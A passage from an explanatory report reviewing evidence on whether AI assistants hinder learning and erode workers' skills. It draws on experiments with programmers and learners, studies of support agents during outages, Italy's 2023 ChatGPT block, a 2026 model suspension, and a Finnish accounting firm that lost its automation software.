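| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
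| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Progressive reliance | Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

Developers who delegated everything and those who had the AI write code and then asked about it began in much the same way, but their quiz scores were 47 points apart. This compares four people with two, so replacing one of them could change the gap a lot. In some cases, poor understanding may also have led to the way people used the AI. Someone who cannot work out how Trio works will probably ask the AI to fix error after error, take a long time and do badly on the quiz, even if those requests do no harm.

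The 12 developers in the three better patterns averaged 69 percent, about the same as the control group. This could mean that people who keep thinking lose nothing by using AI, or that AI held back a group who would otherwise have scored higher than the control group. The 12 may have been more able or more curious than the rest, whereas the control group included people of all kinds.

### Whether independent reasoning makes the difference

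To separate how long people thought before asking for help from how often they asked, Wu and colleagues measured the share of each participant's time on a puzzle that passed before the first request. Someone who thinks for two minutes and then asks for three positions has a higher share than someone who makes a single request straight away. The researchers counted anyone who never asked as having worked alone throughout.

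People with a higher share of independent work improved more, even after the researchers adjusted for initial ability. In the model, one more minute of independent work during the 20-minute phase was associated with 1.5 percent higher accuracy and 2.5 percent faster solving afterwards. The number of requests was not associated with improvement.

This fits the idea that people learn by thinking before they ask, but the evidence is not strong. The interval for the link only just excludes zero, and people were not randomly assigned to think for longer. The short opening test was also a rough measure of ability, so part of the link may reflect talent or patience. An experiment could settle this by making some people wait a few minutes before they can ask for help.

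Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tried to change how people asked AI for help. In August 2026, 704 adults in the UK practised fractions and then took a six-question test without AI. During practice, an AI assistant offered general guidance and gave a complete answer only if explicitly asked. After each problem, some participants saw a short message that described how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to watch for next. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for nothing beyond guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer. Another group got both the messages and the points.

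| Group | Practice score | Problems with a request for the complete answer | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 68% | – | 65% |
| AI only | 77% | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback messages | 79% | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 74% | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 78% | 10% | 64% |

People who received feedback were less likely to ask for complete answers and more likely to solve the test problems (odds ratio 1.51, 95 percent interval 0.98 to 2.33). Maier and colleagues count the improvement on the test problems as significant because the one-sided test they had registered in advance gave p = 0.03. It would not have been significant in a conventional two-sided test, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

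The points seem to have made people use the assistant less for everything, including guidance that might have taught them something. People in the points group asked for help on only 77 percent as many problems as the AI-only group, but they did no better on the test. Using AI less therefore seems unlikely to be enough to improve learning. The group with both interventions asked for the fewest complete answers but still scored slightly below the group with feedback alone, so test scores evidently do not depend only on how many answers people request.

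Across all the groups with AI, people who asked for complete answers more often did worse on the test. A 10-percentage-point increase in such requests was associated with 32 percent lower odds of solving a test problem. Maier and colleagues adjusted for how confident people felt about doing the task without AI, because less confident people asked for more answers and also scored lower. Other differences between people may still affect the result, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

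Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete for ratings. The study used the site's records and was not an experiment, but it covers years rather than minutes. The records do not show who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer quick retries after a failure. Some of these users had also reached the finals of international contests that prohibit AI and supervise contestants in person.

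Yao argues that two kinds of practice can leave the same traces. Programmers who let AI solve the problem learn little, while those who still make the effort and use AI to explain or check the work may learn more than they would by practising alone. Supervised contests should filter out most of the first group, because those programmers cannot get through qualifying rounds without help.

Among users who had not reached the finals, those with an AI pattern one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference of roughly 6 percent of the average gain. Among finalists there was no clear link. In one of the supervised contests, programmers who had started in the AI era and then moved further towards the AI pattern tended to be on higher-scoring teams, although the evidence is borderline (p = 0.055).

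These results fit Yao's argument, but they have other possible explanations. Practice habits may have been changing for reasons other than AI, since the change did not line up closely with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. It was also largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was weaker, and absent on the easiest ones, where AI was most likely to supply a correct first attempt. Finalists also left the site's practice pages more often than other users, and under a looser definition of who remained active, a stronger AI pattern was associated with smaller gains among finalists too. Yao calls the difference between the groups suggestive, and the data don't support a much stronger claim.

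The school experiment is better evidence that the way people get help matters, because it randomly assigned pupils to the plain chatbot or the tutor. The tutor made pupils do more of the work, but its hints may also have explained the mathematics better, so the experiment does not show that independent reasoning caused the difference between the groups.

### Assistants that protect learning

Hints have had fairly good results. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people algebra or statistics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors or no help. People with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than people without help, and learning gains did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hint.

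In the school experiment, students who practised with the tutor did only as well as those who practised without AI. An advantage for AI may have been easier to find in Pardos and Bhandari's study, because the control group had no help, and people who get stuck without help may learn very little. Maier and colleagues, by contrast, showed everyone the correct solution after each practice problem, so their control group could learn from its mistakes without an assistant.

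Making answers less automatic may also help. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, the group with AI and no other intervention scored only 3 points below the group without AI. The researchers point out that fewer than 40 percent of this AI-only group ever asked for a complete answer, whereas 61 percent of the AI group in Liu and colleagues' second experiment used the assistant mainly to get complete answers. Maier and colleagues had also told people beforehand that they would be tested without AI, which may have made them practise more seriously.

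But their assistant may still have done harm. With groups of this size, the 95 percent interval around the 3-point gap runs from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 5. The 6-point loss that Liu and colleagues found is well within that range.

Some commercial assistants already have a learning mode that asks guiding questions and supports the learner's own reasoning. Maier and colleagues mention ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode. They also cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system. A pupil who dislikes hints can usually switch to an ordinary chatbot, but pupils in a controlled experiment may not be able to.

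This is one reason Liu and colleagues dismiss such measures as "band-aids". They want developers to train assistants to value what people will be able to do later, as a good mentor does. That seems a reasonable aim, but they tested only an assistant that gave answers freely, so their experiments don't show how well a differently trained one would work.

Chess computers are an older example of a machine that can add practice rather than replace it. Yao describes research in which training with them raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A chess computer replaces the human opponent, but the player still chooses every move. In many uses of a chatbot, by contrast, the chatbot can take over the part that the learner needs to practise.

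### Short sessions and old models

A fair criticism of these experiments is that most lasted less than an hour. Liu and colleagues gave people 10 to 15 minutes in total and tested them immediately after removing the AI. They acknowledge not knowing whether the effect would last for hours or days, or build up with daily use.

A longer period could make the loss larger or smaller. Learners who copy answers every day would miss much more practice. But a pupil who fails an exam has a good reason to stop copying, and people who work with an assistant for months may gradually pick up its methods. Customer-support agents, for example, still handled chats faster during outages of their assistant than before they first had it, according to the research that Yao cites.

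*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of studies with university students, found that neither the length of the intervention nor the version of the model significantly changed the effect of generative AI on learning. This gives mild support for generalising from short experiments. But the meta-analysis may have missed small differences, and such studies do not necessarily measure learning by testing students without AI.

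The age of the models is a weaker objection for tasks like these. The school experiment used GPT-4 in 2023, and Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, both of which newer models have long since overtaken. But the assistant in Liu and colleagues' experiments already had every solution, and the simulated assistant in the logic puzzles was always right, so a better model could not have given more accurate answers. People learned less in those experiments because they did not work out the answers themselves.

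Better models could still change the result by doing more of the work without being asked. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had to write questions to a chatbot, and some spent up to 11 minutes on this, including time spent rereading the instructions and deciding what to ask. That probably taught them something about the task. Coding agents write and edit programs with much less prompting, so Shen and Tamkin expect them to reduce learning further. Their experiment did not test this prediction, but the prediction is a good reason not to assume that newer tools are safer for learning.

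The best evidence on a longer period comes from Autor and colleagues' experiment with practising patent lawyers, which Yao summarises. Some of the lawyers had access to AI for three months, and it improved the documents they drafted with it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it outperformed the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better than the control group on average, but more of them did very well or very badly.

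Autor and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI sped up learning for some junior lawyers and replaced it for others. Senior lawyers may have gained because they already knew enough to judge a draft and learn from it. If so, an employer that checks only its trainees' average score could miss those learning very little.

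## Workers who lose access to their AI assistant

Researchers had the patent lawyers work without AI as part of a planned test. Outside experiments, people usually lose an assistant because a server crashes, a regulator blocks it or the developer withdraws it. These interruptions affect people doing their ordinary jobs, so they can reveal more than a short quiz about what workers can do alone. But few employers measure work closely enough to learn from them, and days when a system fails may be unusual in other ways.

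### Customer-support agents during outages

The best data come from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,172 support agents who worked for an American company that sells business software to small firms. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by chat. Half of the chats were about payroll and taxes or account access. A chat took about 40 minutes, and agents spent much of that time working out what was wrong.

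The assistant ran on a GPT model. It followed each chat and suggested replies and links to the company's technical documentation. Only the agent could see the suggestions, which they could send, edit or ignore. The developers had trained the assistant on past chats, labelled by outcome and by whether the agent was a top performer, so that it would suggest replies like those the best agents wrote.

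The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour, a gain of 0.30 on an average of 1.97. Their chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, while customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36 percent more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before and the quality of their chats fell slightly. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised trial in Alibaba's customer service, agents with an AI assistant also finished chats sooner, and customers gave them higher ratings.

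New agents who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 resolutions per hour after two months, while those who never had it took eight to ten months. But an agent could also reach that rate by pasting in suggestions without learning anything, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at what happened when the suggestions stopped.

Outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. Normally, 30 to 40 percent of chats had no suggestions, because the assistant did not have one for every message. In one outage, on 10 September 2020, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle, and the share rose to almost 100 percent.

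### What the agents kept

Chats were about 10 to 15 percent shorter with the assistant working than before agents had it, and about 15 to 25 percent shorter during outages. Taken at face value, these figures give a retained share of 1 to 2.5, which would mean agents were at least as fast without the assistant as with it.

That is hard to believe, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim it. They say the outage estimates are noisy and that customers may have had different problems at those times. Agents often handle several chats at once, and they may also have taken on fewer during an outage. Each chat would then end sooner, but the agent might resolve no more issues per hour. The data do not record whether individual chats ended in a solution, so duration is the only measure available for outages. The paper's figures therefore do not allow a reliable estimate of the retained share.

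When an outage came one month after agents got the assistant, they handled chats hardly any faster than before they had it, so they kept almost none of the speed gain. After three months, agents were clearly faster even with the assistant down. Agents who had followed many of its suggestions in their first month improved quickly, while those who had mostly ignored them were no faster during outages, even after months of access.

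Brynjolfsson and colleagues interpret this as learning. Agents who try a suggestion, such as pausing to recap the problem, can see how the customer responds and do the same next time without being prompted, while those who ignore it never find out whether it works. If chats during outages had been easier, agents who ignored the suggestions should have been faster too.

This is a reasonable interpretation, but there are at least two others. Agents chose how closely to follow the advice, so those who followed it may have been quicker learners anyway. Some outages were also partial, so an agent who had logged in before a crash might still get suggestions while a colleague who logged in later did not. If the outage data include many agents who still had suggestions, the ones who usually followed them would look faster because they were still receiving them.

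The September crash seems to have affected nearly everyone who had the assistant, but very few agents had it then, and even in October only about 5 percent of the agents on an average team did. Outages that affected only some servers would allow a better test, because researchers could compare agents who lost the assistant with colleagues on the same shift who still had it.

Lack of effort is less of a concern here than in the online experiments. Managers estimated that bonuses, usually for hitting targets such as chats per hour, made up 20 to 40 percent of an agent's pay, so agents had a reason to work quickly during an outage.

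The results are more reassuring about novices than about experts. The best agents had not become faster with the assistant, so they had no speed gain to keep. Over time they followed its suggestions more often, even though the quality of their chats had declined slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these agents may have been relying on it too much, accepting an adequate reply rather than taking time to write a better one. Chat duration does not indicate whether they also wrote worse replies when they had to work without it.

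### Consultants who briefly did data science

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a spring 2024 experiment in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked on data-science tasks outside their usual skills. Half received access to ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and training in using it for technical problems. The other half received training in using Google and programming question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow. The researchers randomly assigned 986 people, and 487 finished the experiment, with similar dropout in both groups.

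Each consultant got two of three tasks and had 90 minutes for each. The tasks were to clean and combine two datasets in Python, to check statistical advice and interpret the output of machine-learning models, and to predict football results well enough to guide an investment. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would give a wrong answer if a consultant left everything to it. For comparison, 44 of the firm's data scientists did the tasks without AI.

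| Task | Points below data scientists, without ChatGPT | Points below data scientists, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 |

Afterwards everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the group that had used it did no better than the control group. If the control group's score is taken as the consultants' earlier ability, the retained share of the gain is about zero. This estimate is rough because the tasks measured the gain, while a short quiz measured how much of it remained.

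The researchers compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that helps people lift more. In Fortune (2024), they explain that ChatGPT let the consultants do tasks they couldn't do alone, but didn't teach them to do those tasks without it. The consultants depended on the tool for this kind of work, but they had not been deskilled, since most of them had at best a basic knowledge of coding to begin with.

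The quiz was a weak test of what the consultants had learned. One question asked for the probability of three heads in three coin tosses, which many of them could presumably have answered before the experiment. Others asked about facts, such as whether rescaling the data affects certain algorithms. Someone might forget these facts but still have learned how to break a data problem into steps. A second coding task without ChatGPT would have tested this directly, although the control group did so badly on the first one that it seems unlikely anyone could become competent in 90 minutes.

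It is also unclear whether ChatGPT prevented any learning. According to BizTechReports' *Generative AI Instantly Elevates the Aptitude of Knowledge Workers*, consultants who had done the coding task scored the same on the coding question as those who had not. The task may have been too short, or too far beyond the consultants, to teach them anything the quiz could detect. By contrast, the assistant probably did make it harder for the programmers to learn the Trio library.

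Using ChatGPT also made the consultants worse at predicting its mistakes. After the experiment, Wiles and colleagues described four problems that GPT-4 could not solve and asked the consultants how likely it was to solve them. Those who had used ChatGPT could do little of the work without it, and they gave estimates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group's. The researchers recommend that teams include someone who understands data science deeply to check the work of less technical colleagues.

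### Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023, and access returned in late April. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so developers had little time to lose skills by using it. The block is therefore better evidence of how much their work depended on ChatGPT, and how quickly they found workarounds, than of skill loss.

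*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy with those in Austria and France after Italy blocked ChatGPT. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new version of a program on a given day fell by about 50 percent over the first two working days, then recovered. The economists thought that developers had probably lost time finding ways around the block.

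The estimated halving of releases is too large to take literally. If all these developers had been using ChatGPT, losing it would have had to halve their releases. If only half had been using it, those users would have had to stop publishing altogether. Releases are also rare, and the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of about 9 percent to one of about 91 percent. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users who listed no organisation.

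Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper a year later with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They followed more than 36,000 users over the four working days before the block and the four after it, and added Spain to the comparison. The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, in the chance that an Italian user did each activity on a given day. Closing an issue means marking a reported bug or request as dealt with.

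| Users | Produced any output | Closed an issue |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.6 (usual level 23.1%) | −0.5 (usual level 1.4%) |
| Less experienced | +1.9 (usual level 23.4%) | −0.2 (usual level 0.9%) |
| Experienced | −0.8 (usual level 22.9%) | −0.8 (usual level 2.0%) |

Without ChatGPT, less experienced users were about 8 percent more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect was strongest in the first two days and then shrank. Experienced users produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues, a task Kreitmeir and Raschky regard as more routine. Neither the 8 percent rise nor the fall in closed issues is significant at the 5 percent level, although the rise is significant on a similar measure of output.

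One explanation for the less experienced users' results is that ChatGPT had been misleading them. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study in which 52 percent of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and people overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. Beginners may lose more time on a wrong answer than they save with a right one. This would also help explain why novices in customer support benefited from their assistant, since its developers had trained it for one narrow job. But Kreitmeir and Raschky acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

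The measure of experience is also crude, because it counts anyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later as less experienced, even a senior programmer who had just joined. The data also don't show who had been using ChatGPT. If a fifth of the less experienced users had, and the block made no difference to the rest, an average rise of 8 percent would mean that losing ChatGPT made its users about 40 percent more likely to produce something. This seems too large to be due to ChatGPT alone. But Kreitmeir and Raschky found no similar pattern when they repeated the analysis for the previous week and for the week before Easter 2022, so the result isn't easy to dismiss as a holiday effect.

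*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the block, estimates that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7 percent right after it. The fall may have been larger for those who lost access, because the average includes people who got around the block. For example, if half of the developers had kept using ChatGPT and been unaffected, the other half's productivity would have fallen by 17.4 percent on average.

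Kreitmeir and Raschky's second paper gives an interval of roughly −4 to +9 percent for all users, which excludes a fall of 8.7 percent. The results don't necessarily conflict, because that interval is for the chance of producing anything at all on a given day, and a developer who writes half as much code as usual still counts as active.

Developers in Italy could still use other assistants, including GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's country, jumped within days. Many employers ban VPNs on work devices, so VPNs may have been more useful to people coding at home.

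This evidence is a poor guide to what a block would do today. In 2023, a developer typically asked ChatGPT for code and copied it into a project. Coding agents can now edit the project directly, so a developer who lost one would have to take over much more of the work. Newer models also make fewer of the simple errors that may have held beginners back.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, users around the world lost access to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Market Realist's *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?* (2026) reports that on 12 June the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it removed both Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for everyone.

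The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 19 days, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. Users had had the model for only about three days before that, according to Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026). Nobody loses a professional skill in three days, and few companies could have reorganised their work around the model in that time.

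Most people affected also did not have to work without AI. Anthropic's statement mentions only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so subscribers could presumably go back to the Claude models they had used the week before. Their starting point for the retained share was therefore already an assisted score, and the suspension returned them to it. Someone who went from Fable 5 to an older model lost whatever Fable 5 had added, but their performance with the older model does not show what they could do alone.

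The press coverage reports users' complaints but no measurements of their work. Users objected to the long wait and to the terms of the model's return. Subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it, and a new safety filter sent some programming tasks to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that Anthropic then planned to make subscribers pay separately for Fable 5 from 8 July, but postponed this until 12 July after a backlash. Users who could not afford the extra charge would also lose access to the model.

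BridgeMind, which runs coding benchmarks, said that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 before the suspension to 25.9 afterwards, and blamed the new filter. According to IBTimes UK, nobody had independently verified this. The scores measure the model rather than the people using it. If they are accurate, a tool may come back under the same name but do less, and users may then need to do more of the work themselves or check the tool's work more carefully.

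When workers lose access to their AI assistant, their employer could learn much more from the interruption by recording how much work they finish, how many errors colleagues later find in it, and which other tools the workers use. Without a record of those tools, the employer could easily mistake a quick switch to another chatbot for skill.

### Why some workers kept more

The support agents appear to have kept some of what they learned with their assistant when it failed, while the quiz found no sign that the consultants had kept anything. This difference may be partly due to the tests, since researchers timed the agents on their normal work but asked the consultants abstract questions about a field they had just encountered. There are also good reasons to expect that the agents learned more.

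The agents could understand the advice and try it at once. A suggested reply was a sentence or two in plain English about a product they already knew, and the customer's answer soon showed whether it had worked. ChatGPT could also explain its code to the consultants, but people who have never programmed may not know which part of the explanation matters. The consultants could run the code and see that it worked without understanding why, whereas a data scientist might have found the same code useful as advice.

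The agents also had far more repetition than the consultants. In the researchers' data, agents with the assistant handled an average of more than 700 chats each, many of them about similar problems. A good way of asking a customer about a payroll error would be useful again within days. The consultants did only two long tasks, each on a different subject. Most people would forget a Python command after using it once, whether they learned it from ChatGPT or a textbook.

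Agents also had the advantage of still doing some of their work without AI. On a normal day, 30 to 40 percent of their chats had no suggestions, and they followed only about 38 percent of the suggestions they received. This gave them unplanned but regular practice of the kind that some researchers want hospitals to schedule for endoscopists. If a newer assistant answered every message and agents sent its replies unread, they would probably learn less and might forget some of what they knew.

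Having a substitute assistant affects how much work people get done, but not what they can do without AI. An Italian developer who switched from ChatGPT to Copilot could have a productive week and still be unable to write the program alone. That may be good enough for a business, since a second assistant is often cheaper than keeping everyone in practice. But the second assistant has to be available when the first one fails. Two products that run on the same company's model can become unavailable together, and a government order that covers several AI companies could remove most of the alternatives at once.

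## Accountants whose software was taken away

A Finnish accounting company had relied for years on a program that followed fixed rules and did not use AI. Its managers then replaced the program with a system that did not do the same job. By contrast, the developers in Italy had used ChatGPT for only a few months before they lost it, and they could soon switch to another assistant. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues described the trouble that followed the replacement at the accounting company. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), they tried to explain how the accountants had come to depend on the program.

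The company had nearly 1,000 employees and did the accounts of other businesses, including energy companies with complicated assets. The researchers first visited in November 2016 to ask about automation in general. Three accountants said they were struggling with part of their job because the company had dropped a program the year before. By September 2020 the researchers had held 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of them at the company. The 2018 paper draws on the first 18 interviews.

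That paper says the company had used the program for over a decade, a figure that Scientific American repeated in 2026. The later paper gives the dates as 2008 to 2015, or seven years. These dates are probably right, because by then the researchers had done two more interviews with the team leader who managed the program's introduction.

### What the program did

A business spreads the cost of fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars, over the years it keeps them. Accountants call this depreciation. Finnish rules allow a company to record depreciation in its accounts before it deducts the same amount for tax. Suppose a company writes 10,000 euros off a machine in its accounts but deducts only 6,000 from its taxable income. The other 4,000 is left "on the shelf" to be deducted later, and an accountant has to report it on an extra tax form and keep track of it. If nobody adjusts for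 such differences for a few years, the accounts and the tax records stop matching, and it becomes hard to find where the mismatch began.

Before 2008, the accountants did much of this by hand, using a module that did not fit the national rules. With the new program, they only had to enter each asset's price and depreciation method. The program calculated the depreciation, matched the accounts to the tax records and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's own form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The vendor updated the program whenever the law changed.

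In 2015 managers dropped the program because they wanted the whole company to use one accounting system. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to manage them in Excel. The managers had not realised how much the program did, and the accountants could not tell them because they had never noticed some of its functions themselves. One accountant remembered talk of a "luxury feature" that the company decided to leave out, which turned out to be the function that allocated the depreciation differences.

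### What the accountants could not do

After the switch nobody allocated those differences, because the accountants did not know that anyone had to. They found out when clients and the tax agency asked why the balance sheets did not match. The later paper dates this to some months after the switch, but one accountant recalled that it took a year. One client asked how it could trust the company's figures. The company had to bring in the program's vendor to trace the missing amounts and produce correct tax reports.

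The accountants also struggled to find the right figures for tax reports and to handle unusual cases. They could still do their other accounting work, and even the newer ones had plenty of experience with standard depreciation.

Only four people had experienced the loss of skill themselves, and their cases differed. Sue (the researchers changed all the names) had worked at the company for 15 years and had extensive experience with fixed assets, so hers is a case of deskilling. Amy and Mary joined around the time the program arrived and never learned the harder parts of the job, which is closer to never-skilling. Press accounts that say the accountants forgot their work leave out this difference.

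The company had also relied on one specialist, who understood the program best, to keep up with the rules and teach the others. The specialist was unhappy about the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards. If the specialist had stayed, the same four people might have had much less trouble.

### How they recovered

The accountants could still open old client files in an offline copy of the program. They exported its forms to Excel and tried to work out how it had calculated its figures. This was enough for fairly simple cases. They also studied the law and the program's manual, asked colleagues in other departments, and wrote their own manuals. Managers organised workshops on example cases and sent the accountants to Chamber of Commerce courses, which were now compulsory. For the hardest cases, the company bought help from the vendor.

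By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving, but nobody tested whether they had returned to their earlier level. The recovery took up a lot of working time. One accountant who had mainly done basic accounting now spent most of her day on fixed assets, which she disliked.

The company then tried to automate some of the repetitive work again. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and blamed his team's complacency for the trouble. He had told the researchers that profit margins in outsourced accounting were too thin for so much manual work. His view seems reasonable, since seven years of nearly faultless reports may well have been worth two difficult years. The papers do not give the costs needed to check this.

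### Procedure and understanding

An accountant who depends on a program may not know which steps to take without it, or may not understand why the figures come out as they do. The missing allocations are an example of the first problem. Carol, who ran the unit, saw the second when she asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from and was told they came from the program's report.

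Rinta-Kahila and colleagues asked about both kinds of loss but do not say which was harder to repair. Understanding probably was. The accountants could copy the steps from an old form, but an unusual asset may need different steps, and Finnish law gives little practical guidance on choosing them. Understanding would also have helped them notice the missing step, because someone who knows why the accounts and the tax records differ will look for the difference even if no manual mentions it.

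The accountants seem to have regained their understanding by carrying out the procedure themselves. One found it "painstaking" to check tax figures by hand in Excel but said it made the whole process clearer. Bainbridge similarly argued that operators learn how a plant works by running it. The law and the program's manual were available throughout the seven years, so access to the information was evidently not enough.

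### The vicious circle

According to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, people who rely on a program pay less attention to the task and gradually lose the skill. The task then becomes harder for them, so they rely on the program even more. The researchers adapted this loop from a management theory template called "shifting the burden". A tired person who drinks coffee instead of sleeping, for example, may need more and more coffee.

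The interviews give good evidence that relying on the software made the accountants less attentive. They rarely opened the help function that showed how the program had calculated a figure. Amy often stopped listening in training sessions because the program would take care of any change in the law. Mary pasted its ready-made answers into her replies to the tax office without thinking much about them. The accountants also sent reports to the tax office without checking them, although they were legally responsible for them. Sue saw no danger in this because the program worked.

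It is less certain that inattention caused the loss of skill. The accountants thought so in retrospect, and it is plausible, but nobody had tested them before or during those years. The rules also changed nearly every year, so some of what the accountants knew may have become outdated rather than been forgotten. A course on the new rules could update that knowledge fairly quickly, but someone who has forgotten how to handle a difficult case needs practice.

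The last step in the cycle, from lost skill to greater reliance, has the weakest support. The accountants did come to rely on the program more, but they said this was because it kept getting things right. After the company dropped it, they pleaded for the same functions in the new system, but people who had kept all their skills might have done the same to avoid tedious work. The best evidence comes from the recovery, when Mary found that the work became clearer as the team's skills improved and that she no longer had to keep checking the instructions. This suggests that losing skill had probably made the work harder, but it doesn't show that the loss made the accountants rely on the program more.

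This matters to a company considering giving up a system. If skills fade only from lack of practice, the loss should slow once people have forgotten most of what they will forget. If the circle is real, people also become more reluctant to work without the system, and the company will find it harder to give up every year.

There is much better evidence that good results hid the loss. Neither the tax office nor the auditors complained about the reports. John, the team leader, said that nobody recognised the risk because everything went well while they had the program. The company required only its specialist to attend the vendor's training and never assessed the other accountants' skills. Someone seems to have raised the possibility of skill loss, since the researchers list this among the interview themes, but nobody acted on it.

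A help function can't preserve skills if nobody reads its explanations, and this one may even have made the accountants more complacent. The researchers think it reassured them that they could look up an explanation whenever they needed one.

### How far to trust the case

When the accountants described their years of using the program, they knew how badly its removal had gone. They may have remembered themselves as more careless than they were, or overestimated what they could do before 2008. Nobody measured their unaided performance at either point, so we can't calculate how much of their skill they kept.

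The accountants' work may also have been harder after 2015 than before 2008. They used to have at least a module for fixed assets, but after the switch they had only Excel. Some of what looks like lost skill may therefore be the effect of worse tools.

The case also cannot show how common the problem is. Researchers have little to write about when a company drops a program without difficulty, and a company that gets into trouble may prefer to keep it quiet. The researchers presented their model to four people at two other accounting companies, who found it convincing. That is weak support, because people can easily recognise their own workplace in a plausible diagram. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest a better study, comparing similar companies that kept and dropped the same software. Researchers could also ask accountants who still have the software to work through a few cases by hand.

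Even so, the case is valuable because it covers seven years of ordinary work, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed. Many experiments with AI last less than an hour. The evidence also goes beyond the accountants' opinions of their own skills, since clients and the tax agency questioned the balance sheets and the company had to call in outside help. The researchers were not looking for skill loss, and in later interviews they avoided the term until the accountants brought it up. The case is good evidence that a team can lose the ability to do a complex task without noticing, but it provides little evidence of how quickly this happens.

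### Fixed rules and AI

An AI system that works well can hide a loss of skill in the same way. People may stop checking it even if it is less reliable than the accounting program. In a 2025 survey described in Communications of the ACM, knowledge workers said generative AI made tasks seem mentally easier. Hank Lee, one of the researchers, thought it plausible that people who are very confident in AI feel they need to make less effort. This matches the first step of the circle, but a survey of people's impressions does not show that they lose skill.

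The main difference between the accounting program and a language model is that the program applied fixed rules and was almost always right, while a language model can give different answers to the same question, and some may be wrong. Joona Ruissalo, a co-author of the later paper, told Athow (2025) in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating...* that a prompt that has long produced accurate figures may stop doing so when the developer changes the model.

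The accountants' loss of skill did little visible harm until their software was taken away. People who lose the skill to check a language model's answers, however, may accept wrong ones while they are still using the model. Frequent mistakes might keep them alert, so the most dangerous model may be one whose mistakes are rare and convincing.

It could also be harder to recover from losing an AI system. The accountants could learn from old forms because the program had applied the same rules to all of them. A language model's past answers may contain errors and may not follow consistent rules. If the model ran on the developer's servers, users may have no offline copy to consult. But accountants today could ask a different model to explain the tax rules or build a spreadsheet, which might shorten the recovery if someone could check the result.

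AI can also take over a wider range of work than that software did. The Finnish accountants had given up one narrow task, and they relearned it by reading tax law, building spreadsheets and discussing cases with colleagues. Accountants who had handed over the reading and the spreadsheets as well would find it much harder to start again. Jędrzejka, in *The AI paradox*, worries that automating basic accounting tasks will disrupt how accountants develop expertise, but argues from existing literature rather than new evidence.

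## Practice rules for pilots and reactor operators

American regulators require airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators to have practiced a minimum amount recently, whereas the Finnish accounting company never checked whether its accountants could still do the work without their program. Researchers have also tested airline pilots in simulators with the automation off, so aviation offers some of the best evidence on which skills fade and how much practice might preserve them.

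### What cockpit automation does

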